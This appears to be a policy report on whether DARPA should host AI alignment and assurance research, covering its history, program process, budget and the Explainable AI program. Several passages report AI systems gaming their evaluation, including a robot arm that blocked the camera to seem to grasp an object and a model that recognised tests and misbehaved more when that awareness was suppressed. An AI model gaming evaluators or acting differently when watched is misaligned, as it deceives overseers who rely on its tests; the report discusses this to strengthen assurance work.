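# DARPA as a home for AI assurance research rather than standing risk advice

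## What separates AI assurance research from standing risk advice?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the United States Department of Defense agency that funds high-risk research into new military technology. It has six technical offices, and its budget for fiscal year 2024 was $4.122 billion, according to DARPA. Its program managers, who each serve for a few years, design research programs and choose companies, universities and laboratories to carry them out. Several of those programs have dealt with when people can trust artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2026 the agency has also funded AI alignment research through a program called AI Forge.

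Whether the Defense Department should rely on DARPA for its alignment work depends on the type of work. Studying how AI systems fail requires much of the same knowledge as warning the department's leaders about a particular danger, but the two tasks make different demands on an institution.

### DARPA and technological surprise

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* recounts that both countries had been working on satellites openly, but many Americans had never imagined that the Soviets would be first. On February 7, 1958, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy issued the directive that created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later added "Defense" to the front of its name. The agency first worked on space technology, ballistic missile defense and solid propellants, according to DARPA's *ARPA is born*. It sat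 directly under the secretary of defense, Van Atta notes in a history of the agency.

DARPA's original mission was to prevent technological surprise. The mission later expanded, and DARPA's *Strategic Vision* describes it as preventing surprise for the United States and creating it for adversaries. Creating surprise means building something that adversaries did not expect and cannot quickly match, such as stealth aircraft.

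Preventing surprise is harder to define, and it can sound like a warning service. Robert Sproull, who directed the agency from 1963 to 1965, considered it central to the job. His example was a Soviet laser built before Americans knew that lasers existed. His remedy was to fund research by strong people in university and military laboratories, so that someone on the American side would already be close to the idea. Jack Ruina, the director before Sproull, thought the fear overblown because a rival's experiment might come as a shock, but a finished weapon would not. Both men were discussing foreign threats, whereas alignment concerns dangers that arise inside one's own systems. Alignment can be included under "preventing surprise", but that stretches the original idea.

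DARPA also hands off its projects early. Its programs aim at proof of concept, and other organizations then lead the effort to put the technology to use.

### Alignment failures and assurance

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including in situations not met in training. Some writers also include whether a system's effects on society are good. The Pentagon's AI lexicon treats alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in what they do and produce. This wording is weak because a model can score well for as long as it is being measured and still be pursuing the wrong objective.

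This possibility is central to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Off Target* begins with ordinary unreliability, which the military knows well. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace a fault like that through explicit rules, but they can't do so with a neural network, whose behavior comes from the interaction of up to trillions of learned numbers.

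Misalignment adds a further problem, because a system can learn the wrong goal and still behave correctly throughout training. In one experiment, researchers trained a software agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge as before. It had learned to go right, which nobody could have distinguished from learning to get the coin during training because the two goals produced identical behavior. This is called goal misgeneralization.

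For a military user three things follow:

- Tests can miss the fault entirely if they resemble the training conditions, and war is a reliable source of conditions that do not, with an enemy working to produce more of them.
- Better capability may not help. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things becomes, with improvement, better at finding the wrong things.
- The errors point the same way. An unreliable logistics program wastes some effort here and there, while a misaligned one keeps pushing toward the wrong result and may work against attempts to correct it.

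CNAS also describes reward hacking, in which a system earns its training reward without doing the task. One robot arm was trained on human feedback to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that evaluators thought it had grasped the object. A sufficiently capable model may also detect that it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

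It is uncertain how much of this applies to military use. CNAS concedes that misalignment has so far been worse in experiments than in deployed products, and that there is little research on whether a military setting makes it more likely. The argument that it might is reasonable but mostly inference. Military work calls for secrecy and deception in authorized settings, whereas developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

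AI assurance means producing evidence to justify confidence that an AI system will behave as required in a stated use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work in the Defense Department, where most of them are employed. The developer first claims that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The developer then builds an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the claim is true. The people who must rely on the system review the case and accept or reject it. After the system is fielded, its operators must keep the case true by monitoring for drift, investigating incidents, and reassessing the system at regular intervals and after every major change.

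Applying the procedure to the coin agent shows how the two ideas depend on each other. An accurate assurance case could cover only courses with the coin on the right. Somebody had to think of moving the coin to discover that limit, and finding out which conditions to vary is a large part of the purpose of alignment research. Assurance in turn imposes a discipline that discussion of alignment often lacks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of replacing established safety methods with ill-defined terms, thereby lowering the thresholds that military systems have to meet. The charge is broad, but it is a good reason to ask which claim about which system any alignment result would support.

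### Four jobs

"Work on AI risk" in a defense ministry can mean at least four things.

| Job | What it produces | For whom | Clock | Independence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Methods and findings that apply to many systems | Developers, testers, other researchers | Years, then the project ends | Freedom to pursue and report unwelcome results |
| Testing | A judgment on one system in one use | Whoever decides to buy or field it | The system's own schedule, and again after major changes | Separation from its builders and buyers |
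| Standing risk advice | Warnings, including on questions nobody asked | Department leaders and Congress | Continuous | Control over its own agenda, and safety from reprisal |
| Oversight | A binding order to change, delay or stop | Those who answer for the system's use | Set decision points, and after incidents | Authority from outside the program |

The most obvious gap to fill is in research. In *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Matthew Johnson (2025) listed the "nascency" of alignment tradecraft and testing among the conditions the Pentagon faced; Johnson was then its chief of responsible AI. CNAS expects AI companies to underinvest in alignment because they are competing for customers, and it names DARPA as one of three federal agencies that should fund the missing work. A research project can fail without harming anyone, as long as nobody has fielded a system relying on its results.

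Congress has already specified in law what independent testing requires. Section 139 of the US Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* establishes a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E. Operational testing means trying a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may take views directly to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval. According to the summary of the law in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

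The same director is by law the secretary's principal adviser on operational testing, so one office can hold two of the four jobs. But standing risk advice covers more than any single test. It is continuing, independent advice on dangers from a body that can choose its questions and that decision-makers must hear. For example, the CNAS paper suggests that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers, because if one family of models came to dominate national security work, a flaw in that family would affect all the work that relied on it at once. Testing one model would not reveal this danger. Someone has to look at all the purchases together and raise the problem before the department signs the contracts.

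Oversight is the power to inspect and to require a change, a delay or a stop. For example, the law on operational testing bars a major weapon from going beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational testing is complete (Counsel Stack, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*). Program managers in the Army or Navy must by law follow this rule, whereas they could ignore an adviser.

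Such power applies only to what the written rules cover. Programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster way of buying weapons, fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also omits AI tools that recommend targets or rank courses of action for a commander. A language model that helps plan a strike could therefore fall outside both DOT&E's mandate and the directive.

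### Six criteria for a home

Comparing the jobs yields six things to ask of any organization that might take on alignment work.

Technical skill comes first because the methods are immature. A body that cannot tell whether a system has learned to "go right" or to "get the coin" will produce checklists. Johnson also listed gaps in the assurance workforce, so skilled people are scarce wherever the work is housed.

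**Speed** has become more important. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025, ordered arrangements for fielding the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. If each new model counts as a major change, the procedure that Kapusta and colleagues propose would require a reassessment every time. Advisers and testers must keep pace with these releases. A four-year research program cannot, but it does not need to if it produces methods that carry over from one model to the next.

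**Continuity** matters because assurance becomes less reliable as systems drift, users find new uses for them, and adversaries adapt. Someone must still be there years later with the records and some memory of why the first assessors set the limits where they did.

**Access to deployed systems** matters because misalignment may appear only in real use, particularly in models that recognize when they are being tested. DOT&E can place observers at operational tests and obtain records and data, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*. An adviser on AI risk would want at least that much access, plus information on how the developer trained the model, since CNAS reports that standard safety evaluations miss some flaws introduced in training.

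The January strategy shows why **independence** matters. It ranks the danger of moving too slowly above the danger of "imperfect alignment", and it lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. An official who concluded that a model was too poorly aligned to field would be contradicting the secretary's stated policy, and would need some protection to do so.

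The last criterion is **a recipient obliged to listen**. This is weaker than oversight because the recipient must hear the warning, and perhaps answer it, but may still decide to go ahead. Standing risk advice needs such a recipient, while research can manage without one, since a good method may find users on its own merits.

These criteria conflict, so one organization is unlikely to score well on all six. The people with the best access to deployed systems usually work for the commands that want those systems, which makes them less independent. Rotating in new experts every few years keeps skill high but breaks continuity.

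Some people would put alignment work wherever the strongest technical managers are, which in the Defense Department often means DARPA. They think the shortage is of knowledge, and that a permanent office set up before the methods exist could offer little except worry. Others want a lasting body that can warn of risks. They can accept the case for DARPA's talent and still object that a flaw may turn up two years after a program ends and its manager leaves, in a system that nobody at the agency is watching.

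A permanent office can also be weakened. DOT&E's independence is set in statute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 of its civilian posts in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Congress had told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing, but the office had not done so as of May 2026, according to Military Times.

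## How does a DARPA program start, run and end?

Staff losses have weakened DOT&E, but DARPA plans for turnover. About a quarter of its program managers leave every year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency considers this turnover a strength because people on short terms come "to get something done, not build a career."

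DARPA has a small staff for its budget. DARPA (2024) counted about 250 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who together oversaw about 300 research and development projects. The agency has no laboratories of its own, so others do the research. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62 percent of it by value, universities 18 percent and government laboratories 11 percent. Nonprofits, federally funded research centers and foreign groups did the rest.

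*Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021) describes the process first-hand. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, was a program manager from 2011 to 2014 and created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which cost $80 million over four and a half years. The program studied formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software does what its specification requires. The prevailing view at the time was that formal methods worked only on toy problems. HACMS was assurance research, although it dealt with conventional software rather than machine learning.

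### Hiring the manager

Applicants for program manager must send a résumé and a preliminary proposal for a new program, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*. They must be US citizens and able to hold a security clearance. The first appointment lasts two years, and DARPA may extend it to four. Military officers can also take the job, initially for two years. DARPA's *How Military Can Serve* gives their ranks as O-4 to O-6 (major to colonel in the Army).

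Fisher gave the maximum appointment as six years, and the law still allows that. Under the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering*, as amended through December 2024, DARPA's director may fill up to 140 positions without following the usual civil service rules on appointments. These appointments can last four years, plus two more if the director decides the agency's efficiency requires it. Pay can reach 150 percent of the vice president's.

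DARPA and DOT&E both need people who understand machine learning, but the same law gives DOT&E this kind of hiring authority for only ten positions, fewer than DARPA has, and sets a lower ceiling on their basic pay.

DARPA can also borrow people. Tufts kept paying Fisher's salary while DARPA reimbursed the university, so she kept her tenure. Someone with a permanent post to return to has less to lose if a program fails, which suits risky research. But it also means the person who knows a program best usually has another job waiting.

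### From an idea to an approved program

A new manager's first task is to get a program approved, which Fisher said takes roughly one to six months. Many managers prepare by answering a set of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight of them, which in paraphrase are:

1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this today, and where do their methods fall short?
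3. What is new about the approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What would the work cost?
7. How many years would it need?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, would show whether it had succeeded?

Fisher added a ninth question: why should DARPA be the one to do it? An idea that the Army or a company would fund anyway does poorly on that question.

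DARPA uses the questions to decide whether to take a chance on a program, so "risks" mostly means the ways the research could fail. None of the eight questions is directly about the harm the technology could do if it worked. A manager can raise such harm under the fourth or fifth question. The list doesn't require a separate plan for addressing it, but some programs have one. For example, a program on drugs that keep sleep-deprived troops alert included a plan to discuss the ethical, legal and societal implications.

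Some former DARPA managers valued the habit of mind behind the Heilmeier questions more than their exact wording. In The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*, one of them, Steven Buchsbaum, called the questions a "useful conversation starter."

The manager then presents the program to the Tech Council, which consists of the heads of the technical offices and the agency's leaders. The manager presents for thirty minutes, answers questions for another thirty, and soon hears whether to go ahead or start again. The director and deputy director approve every new program.

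This is a very short chain for a decision worth tens of millions of dollars. DARPA's program managers also have to invent their programs, whereas those at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of American academic science, generally inherit existing ones.

### Choosing the teams

After approval, the manager drafts a broad agency announcement, the public document that sets out the program's goals and invites proposals. Fisher called it a "meta-grant proposal" because it describes work that other people will propose to do. She thought clarity was essential because a program fails if the research teams misunderstand what the manager wants. Around the same time, the manager usually holds a proposers' day to explain the program and take questions.

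Each technical office also keeps a general announcement open for ideas that don't fit a current program. The office that handles most AI work issued its latest announcement in June 2026 (DARPA, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*, 2026).

Fisher judged the proposals for HACMS against published criteria, with help from a committee of government experts. NSF managers must use peer review panels and choose mainly by the panels' rankings. According to the Congressional Research Service, a DARPA manager may consult reviewers but is not required to, and in effect makes the selection. The manager can therefore back an approach that most specialists consider hopeless, as many considered formal methods, but the choice depends heavily on one person's judgment. In the same report, the Service raises the concern that current and former managers find their own successors, often within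 the same circle of researchers, which could narrow the range of ideas.

DARPA can pay the winning teams through ordinary contracts or "other transactions", which are agreements that need not comply with federal procurement regulations. Congress authorized DARPA to use other transactions in 1989, before any other part of the Defense Department. They help DARPA recruit companies that would otherwise refuse government work, which could easily include AI developers.

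### Phases, tests and cuts

Most programs run in phases. The program manager sets milestones before work begins, and a team's progress toward them determines whether it keeps its funding. For example, each phase of ASIMOV, DARPA's program on measuring the ethical behavior of autonomous weapons, has its own metrics.

Several teams often work on the same problem in different ways. A chapter in the book *The DARPA Model* calls this a "portfolio policy", in which the agency pays for several ideas and learns which ones work. The manager may also bring the teams together regularly to learn from one another, so they have to share what they find even while competing for the next phase's money.

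Fisher followed the teams through site visits, meetings and progress reports. She looked for groups that needed more money or help working together, and for approaches no longer worth pursuing. If an idea isn't working, a program manager can end the project quickly and move the funds elsewhere, though the office director and DARPA's director must agree.

DARPA commonly pays a separate group, often from a government laboratory, to run the tests so that teams do not grade their own work. In an unusually demanding test for the HACMS program in 2017, professional hackers attacked a Boeing helicopter while it was flying with two test pilots on board. The hackers knew the system well and started with full control of one partition (a sealed-off section) of its mission computer. They tried to break out of that partition and disrupt the flight, but failed. In 2021, DARPA invited anyone at the DEF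 CON hacking conference to break wirelessly into a small open-source helicopter running HACMS software, and nobody succeeded.

That is strong evidence about particular aircraft and attacks, and the generous head start makes the first result more convincing. But it doesn't show what an attacker with a different starting point could have done. An evaluator working for a DARPA program is also generally independent of the research teams but not of DARPA. That is enough independence to decide which team has the better method, but less than the law requires for operational tests of whether soldiers can depend on a system.

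### The end of a program

Programs last three to five years on average, and then DARPA moves its resources to other priorities. DARPA warns in a notice on its archived program pages (*Our Research*) that managers and support teams typically move on and may no longer be available to answer questions about their work.

Managers often leave before their programs end. Fisher ran only the first half of HACMS, and the helicopter test took place about three years after she left. Managers now usually serve at most four years, so one who spends six months winning approval and perhaps another six getting teams under contract has three years left. A program as long as HACMS would need a second manager even if everything went smoothly.

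The arrangement suits research better than assuring systems in use. DARPA can pay for the first version of an assurance case, but another organization has to keep the case accurate while the system is in service. Whether one does so depends on transition, the handover of a program's results.

Some memory of past work survives when former staff return. Fisher came back in 2021 as deputy director of her old office. Tyler McQuade, a program manager from 2013, returned in August 2025 as deputy director of the whole agency, according to DARPA. Such returns are a weak substitute for institutional memory, and critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say that high turnover can lead managers to duplicate earlier work. Support staff also start on limited terms of up to four years, although DARPA's *Government Civilians* notes that their posts can become permanent. In 2015 Congress repealed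 the requirement that DARPA submit a strategic plan every two years, which had been a written source of continuity.

### Money and openness

Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 in its regular appropriation. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document, shows another $467 million from a separate law. The 2027 request is $5.039 billion.

The Defense Department sorts research and development money into numbered categories, from 6.1 for basic research to 6.7 for improving systems already in use. Apart from management costs, nearly all of DARPA's money is in the first three.

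| Category | Type of work | Share of DARPA's budget, 2021 | Usual openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | Seeking knowledge with no particular product in view | 15% | Teams can normally publish freely |
| 6.2, applied research | Working toward a recognized military need | 39% | Normally open on a university campus, less certain in companies |
| 6.3, advanced technology development | Building prototypes and trying them out | 44% | Often subject to review before publication, export controls or secrecy |

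These are defaults, and the terms of a particular award can differ. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* says that the agency "fully supports scientific exchange", in line with national policy.

Outsiders can check alignment methods funded under 6.1, and AI companies can adopt them, but the researchers may never see a military system. Work under 6.3 is closer to real equipment and missions, though fewer people can look for mistakes in it. DARPA has money for both. Basic research (6.1) rose from 3 percent of its budget in 1996 to 15 percent in 2021, and the 2027 request includes $2.439 billion, or 48 percent, for 6.3.

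DARPA's budget makes it hard to tell how much money goes to AI assurance, because many of the line items are broad. For example, a basic research line called "Emerging Opportunities" merges several older lines and has a 2026 request of $360.5 million, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*.

DARPA has no funding in the later categories, which pay for developing a system for deployment and then improving it. It therefore has little direct access to deployed systems unless a military service grants it.

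### The six technical offices

On May 20, 2026, DARPA (2026) announced new names for two offices. The Information Innovation Office (I2O) became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), and the Microsystems Technology Office became the Multi X Office. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the changes reflected a "continuous alignment of investment strategy" with the agency's mission (*DARPA renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*, 2026).

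An earlier office named IPTO funded some of the foundations of modern computing and networking, and DARPA says it wants to return to first principles. The new IPTO keeps I2O's subject matter, so older documents that place AI programs in I2O refer to what is now IPTO. The Multi X Office has changed more, since its work now extends from electronic components to the complete systems that use them.

The other four offices kept their names:

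- The Biological Technologies Office works on troops' health and readiness, and on uses of biology such as sensors and new materials.
- The Defense Sciences Office covers a wide range of basic science, including materials, sensing, computation and emerging threats.
- The Strategic Technology Office develops sensors, communications and ways of linking many systems in battle.
- The Tactical Technology Office designs aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and spacecraft.

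DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) is the natural place for alignment work. *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* lists the aim to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests" under AI innovation, next to more energy-efficient AI and AI for use at the edge of military networks. This is a research goal of one office, whose director can change it, and the agency as a whole has no duty to pursue it. The under secretary for research and engineering directs and controls DARPA, so its director no longer reports straight to the secretary of defense, as the first directors did.

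### Does the model explain the successes?

Scholars disagree about which part of this arrangement matters most. Erica Fuchs, who studies technology policy, treated the program managers as central in a 2009 article on how to clone DARPA. In 2011, William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta added conditions that lie outside any one program. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the argument, DARPA has supported some technologies through several generations of projects, had ties to the department's leaders and to a wider community of innovators, and sometimes created the first market for a new technology.

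If good managers with wide freedom are enough, DARPA can begin work on alignment as soon as it hires a few. If Bonvillian and Van Atta are right, one program will achieve little without follow-on programs and someone in the Defense Department who wants to buy the results. Their account looks more plausible for assurance, because a test method has no effect on safety until someone uses it to make a decision.

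A common objection to both accounts is that people pick DARPA's successes after the fact. The agency's own list of successes includes the internet, stealth aircraft, miniature GPS receivers and early investment in mRNA vaccines. The Congressional Research Service also lists failures. In the 1970s DARPA paid for research on telepathy and psychokinesis. It also supported a project to build a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, which DARPA's director ended before Congress could examine it. In 2011 a hypersonic test vehicle exploded nine minutes into a planned thirty-minute flight, and a 2020 contest for launching satellites closed without a winner.

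DARPA's dozen famous successes over nearly seventy years don't show how often its projects produce useful results. If it has about 300 projects at a time and each lasts about four years, roughly 75 end every year, or 750 in a decade. The rate of useful results among them could be high or very low. DARPA replies that it judges the whole portfolio, and that a perfect record would mean it was taking too little risk. This is reasonable, but an agency that chose its projects badly could give the same reply. A better test would be to follow every program that began in a given year, or to compare the ideas that the Tech Council approved with those it narrowly rejected.

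The objection mainly weakens the stronger claim, that DARPA helped create important technologies because its managers had short terms and freedom. It does less to weaken the claim that DARPA helped create those technologies, which is well documented.

The government has copied DARPA's model in other agencies, including the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity for the spy agencies and the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E). Critics point to uneven results among these agencies. Bonvillian and Van Atta's account would help explain such results, because a new agency can copy DARPA's use of managers and deadlines without gaining a customer for its inventions. The Defense Department can buy what DARPA invents, but the Energy Department buys few of the batteries or power plants that ARPA-E's research might improve.

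Van Atta also told Congress in 2007 that a crucial part of DARPA's success was its ability to avoid "becoming wedded to the last problem it tried to solve." This trait is useful in a research agency but would be a serious defect in a body meant to watch one danger for twenty years.

### Fixed metrics and fast-moving models

Answering Heilmeier's eighth question means setting a program's tests in advance. This works well if the field changes little before the tests are taken, but AI is currently changing too fast. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

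If that rate holds, the growth after *t* months is 2 raised to the power *t*/3.6. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025.

| Months elapsed | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 3-fold | about 1.8-fold |
| 12 | about 10-fold | about 3.3-fold |
| 24 | about 100-fold | about 11-fold |

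The numbers are uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. For one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the range was 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference of about four months of progress at the November rate.

The growth rate could also change. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. Even at the older, slower rate, time horizons would grow elevenfold during a two-year program.

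Suppose a manager writes an announcement for a program to produce a monitor that catches an AI agent misbehaving. The best models can handle three-hour tasks at the time, so a final test on thirty-hour tasks looks ambitious. If review and contracting take six months, the best models can handle tasks of more than nine hours when the research begins, and they pass thirty hours six months later. When the two-year program ends, they can handle tasks of nearly 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The team may meet its target but deliver a monitor for agents that nobody uses any more.

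Progress in commercial models makes the program's job harder, because the models it has to assure keep changing. The problem would have been milder if the goal had been to build an agent that could do thirty-hour tasks, since a commercial model would have met that goal first and DARPA could have stopped paying. Longer tasks give an agent more steps in which to go wrong, and evidence from short tasks may not carry over to them. But the time horizon does not measure how hard a model is to monitor, so the table does not show that monitoring becomes 100 times harder in two years.

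One remedy is to tie the target to the strongest model available on the day of the test. The announcement could require the monitor to catch, say, 95 percent of the faults deliberately planted in that model. The target would then stay current as models improve, but results from different phases would no longer be comparable, since a fall from 95 to 80 percent could mean a worse monitor or a more capable model. Including the same older model in every test would help to tell which.

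A manager can also make some changes midway through a program. Accounts by Fisher and the Congressional Research Service suggest that the easiest are moving money between teams, dropping an approach or giving a promising one more resources. Adding newer models to the tests should also be possible if the agreements with the teams allow it. Changing a milestone already in a contract takes negotiation, and "other transactions" leave more freedom to tailor the terms. A substantially different goal would probably need a new pitch and a new announcement, which take months, and the models improve again in that time.

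Too much flexibility is dangerous because a manager who rewrites the final test after seeing the teams' results can make almost any program appear to succeed. The separate evaluators are better placed to choose the new test, and they should do so before the teams report.

A shorter cycle avoids part of the problem. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides by the manager of AI Forge, presents the program's six-month project cycles as the remedy for rigid, multi-year government procurement. At METR's November rate, though, the models' time horizon would still triple within each cycle.

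## What did the Explainable AI program find?

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program paid researchers to build machine learning systems that could explain their decisions to the people using them. DARPA conceived it in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives the program's goal as helping users understand, trust and manage AI systems.

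David Gunning, the first program manager, was on loan from a government laboratory, much as Fisher was from Tufts. Gunning's plan, which he presented to prospective teams in the talk *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), already included the psychology of explanation as well as machine learning. Matt Turek was managing the program by the time it ended.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had made AI more accurate but left no explicit rules to trace. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a trade-off in which the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. They illustrate it with a graph labeled "notional", so the trade-off was a starting assumption, not a result the program had measured.

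### Strategies, problems and measures

DARPA funded three broad strategies for getting explanations without losing much accuracy:

- **Deep explanation** modifies a neural network, or adds a second one, so that it learns features people can recognize or produces an explanation in words. One system could label a bird a downy woodpecker and point to the red spot on its crown.
- **Interpretable models** have a structure that people can inspect directly, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes.
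- **Model induction** treats the original system as a black box. Researchers vary the inputs, record the outputs, and fit a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

Eleven teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, software recommends items from a mass of images and video, and an intelligence analyst decides which ones to report. In autonomy, an operator sends out a drone or another machine and decides which missions to give it next time. Three teams worked on both problems, three only on autonomy and five only on analytics. Most teams used civilian stand-ins, including cooking videos, pictures of pedestrians, driving simulators and the strategy game StarCraft II.

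A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied explanation itself. In its account, a good explanation improves the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works and when it fails. A better mental model should improve the user's performance and lead to appropriate trust, which means knowing when to rely on the system. The team proposed separate measures for each step, because a user can like an explanation without learning anything from it.

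The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, gave the teams a template for experiments in which people did the same task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a conventional system that could not explain itself. The first phase lasted 18 months and the second 30.

The plan for comparing the teams seems to have become less strict. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) scheduled tests on common problems for the second phase. Two years later, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems. This let each team work on problems that suited its method, but it makes the methods hard to rank.

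### Finding concepts inside a network

Network dissection, from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a good example of deep explanation. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and ski resorts. XAI paid for part of the work.

The network's last convolutional layer, where it has combined simple shapes into more complex patterns, has 512 units. Each unit responds more strongly to some parts of an image than to others. The method has four steps:

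1. Run many images through the network and mark the places where a unit's response is in its top 1 percent.
2. Use a separate program to mark where each of 1,825 concepts, such as "tree" or "airplane", appears in the same images.
3. For every unit and concept, divide the area where the two sets of marks overlap by the area that either one covers. Label the unit with the concept that scores highest.
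4. Set the unit's output to zero and see which kinds of scene the network can no longer recognize.

The scene labels did not include airplanes as objects, yet one unit had become an airplane detector. Its overlap score was only 9 percent, but its response alone separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy on a different set of images.

The fourth step matters most for assurance because it tests whether the network uses what the unit detects. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. The table gives the results of removing more units.

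| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance: 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

So the network relied almost entirely on 20 units to recognize ski resorts, and used them for very little else. The same method helped explain an attack in which tiny changes to a picture made the network mistake a ski resort for a bedroom. The changes weakened the responses of the snow and mountain units and strengthened those of the bed and sofa units.

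*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes an earlier version of network dissection because matching a unit to a concept does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept, and because only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. The removal experiments largely resolve the first objection for this network. The second still applies, since the last layer had units for only 51 of the 335 object classes that the labeling program could detect. A tester who finds no unit for "child" or "ambulance" can't conclude that the network ignores children or ambulances, because it may represent them across many units.

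### Building a causal model of a network

Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, wanted explanations that would answer "what if" questions, such as whether a car would still have turned if no pedestrian had been there. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) describes how the team produced such explanations for image classifiers, including one that detects pedestrians.

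The team first trained three or four autoencoders and placed them at different depths in the classifier. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses information and then rebuilds it. Training rewarded each one for keeping the classifier's final answer the same and for compressing the information into a few "concepts", meaning smooth, separate patterns that a person might recognize.

Next came the experiments. The team ran images through the classifier and switched off each concept at random, with a probability of 0.1, recording what happened to the later concepts and the final answer. It reduced each concept to a high or low value and fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which each layer of concepts depends on the layer before. The effect of a concept on an answer is then

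Effect = P(answer | do(concept = value), evidence) − P(answer | evidence)

The "do" means the experimenter sets the concept's value instead of observing it. This separates causes from correlations. If photographs of pedestrians usually include pavement, a pavement concept will often accompany the answer "pedestrian", but forcing it off will change the answer only if the classifier relies on it. Averaging over the values a concept could take gives its expected effect.

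In the pedestrian detector, a concept that appeared to trace a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, while one for feet had an effect of 0.0007, so the classifier apparently relied little on feet. But people named these concepts by looking at sample images, and the paper does not name the concept with the largest effect, 0.175. The team also adjusted the training weights by hand until the output "seemed reasonable", which could favor concepts that look sensible to people over those that describe the network best.

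### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to Turek's slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

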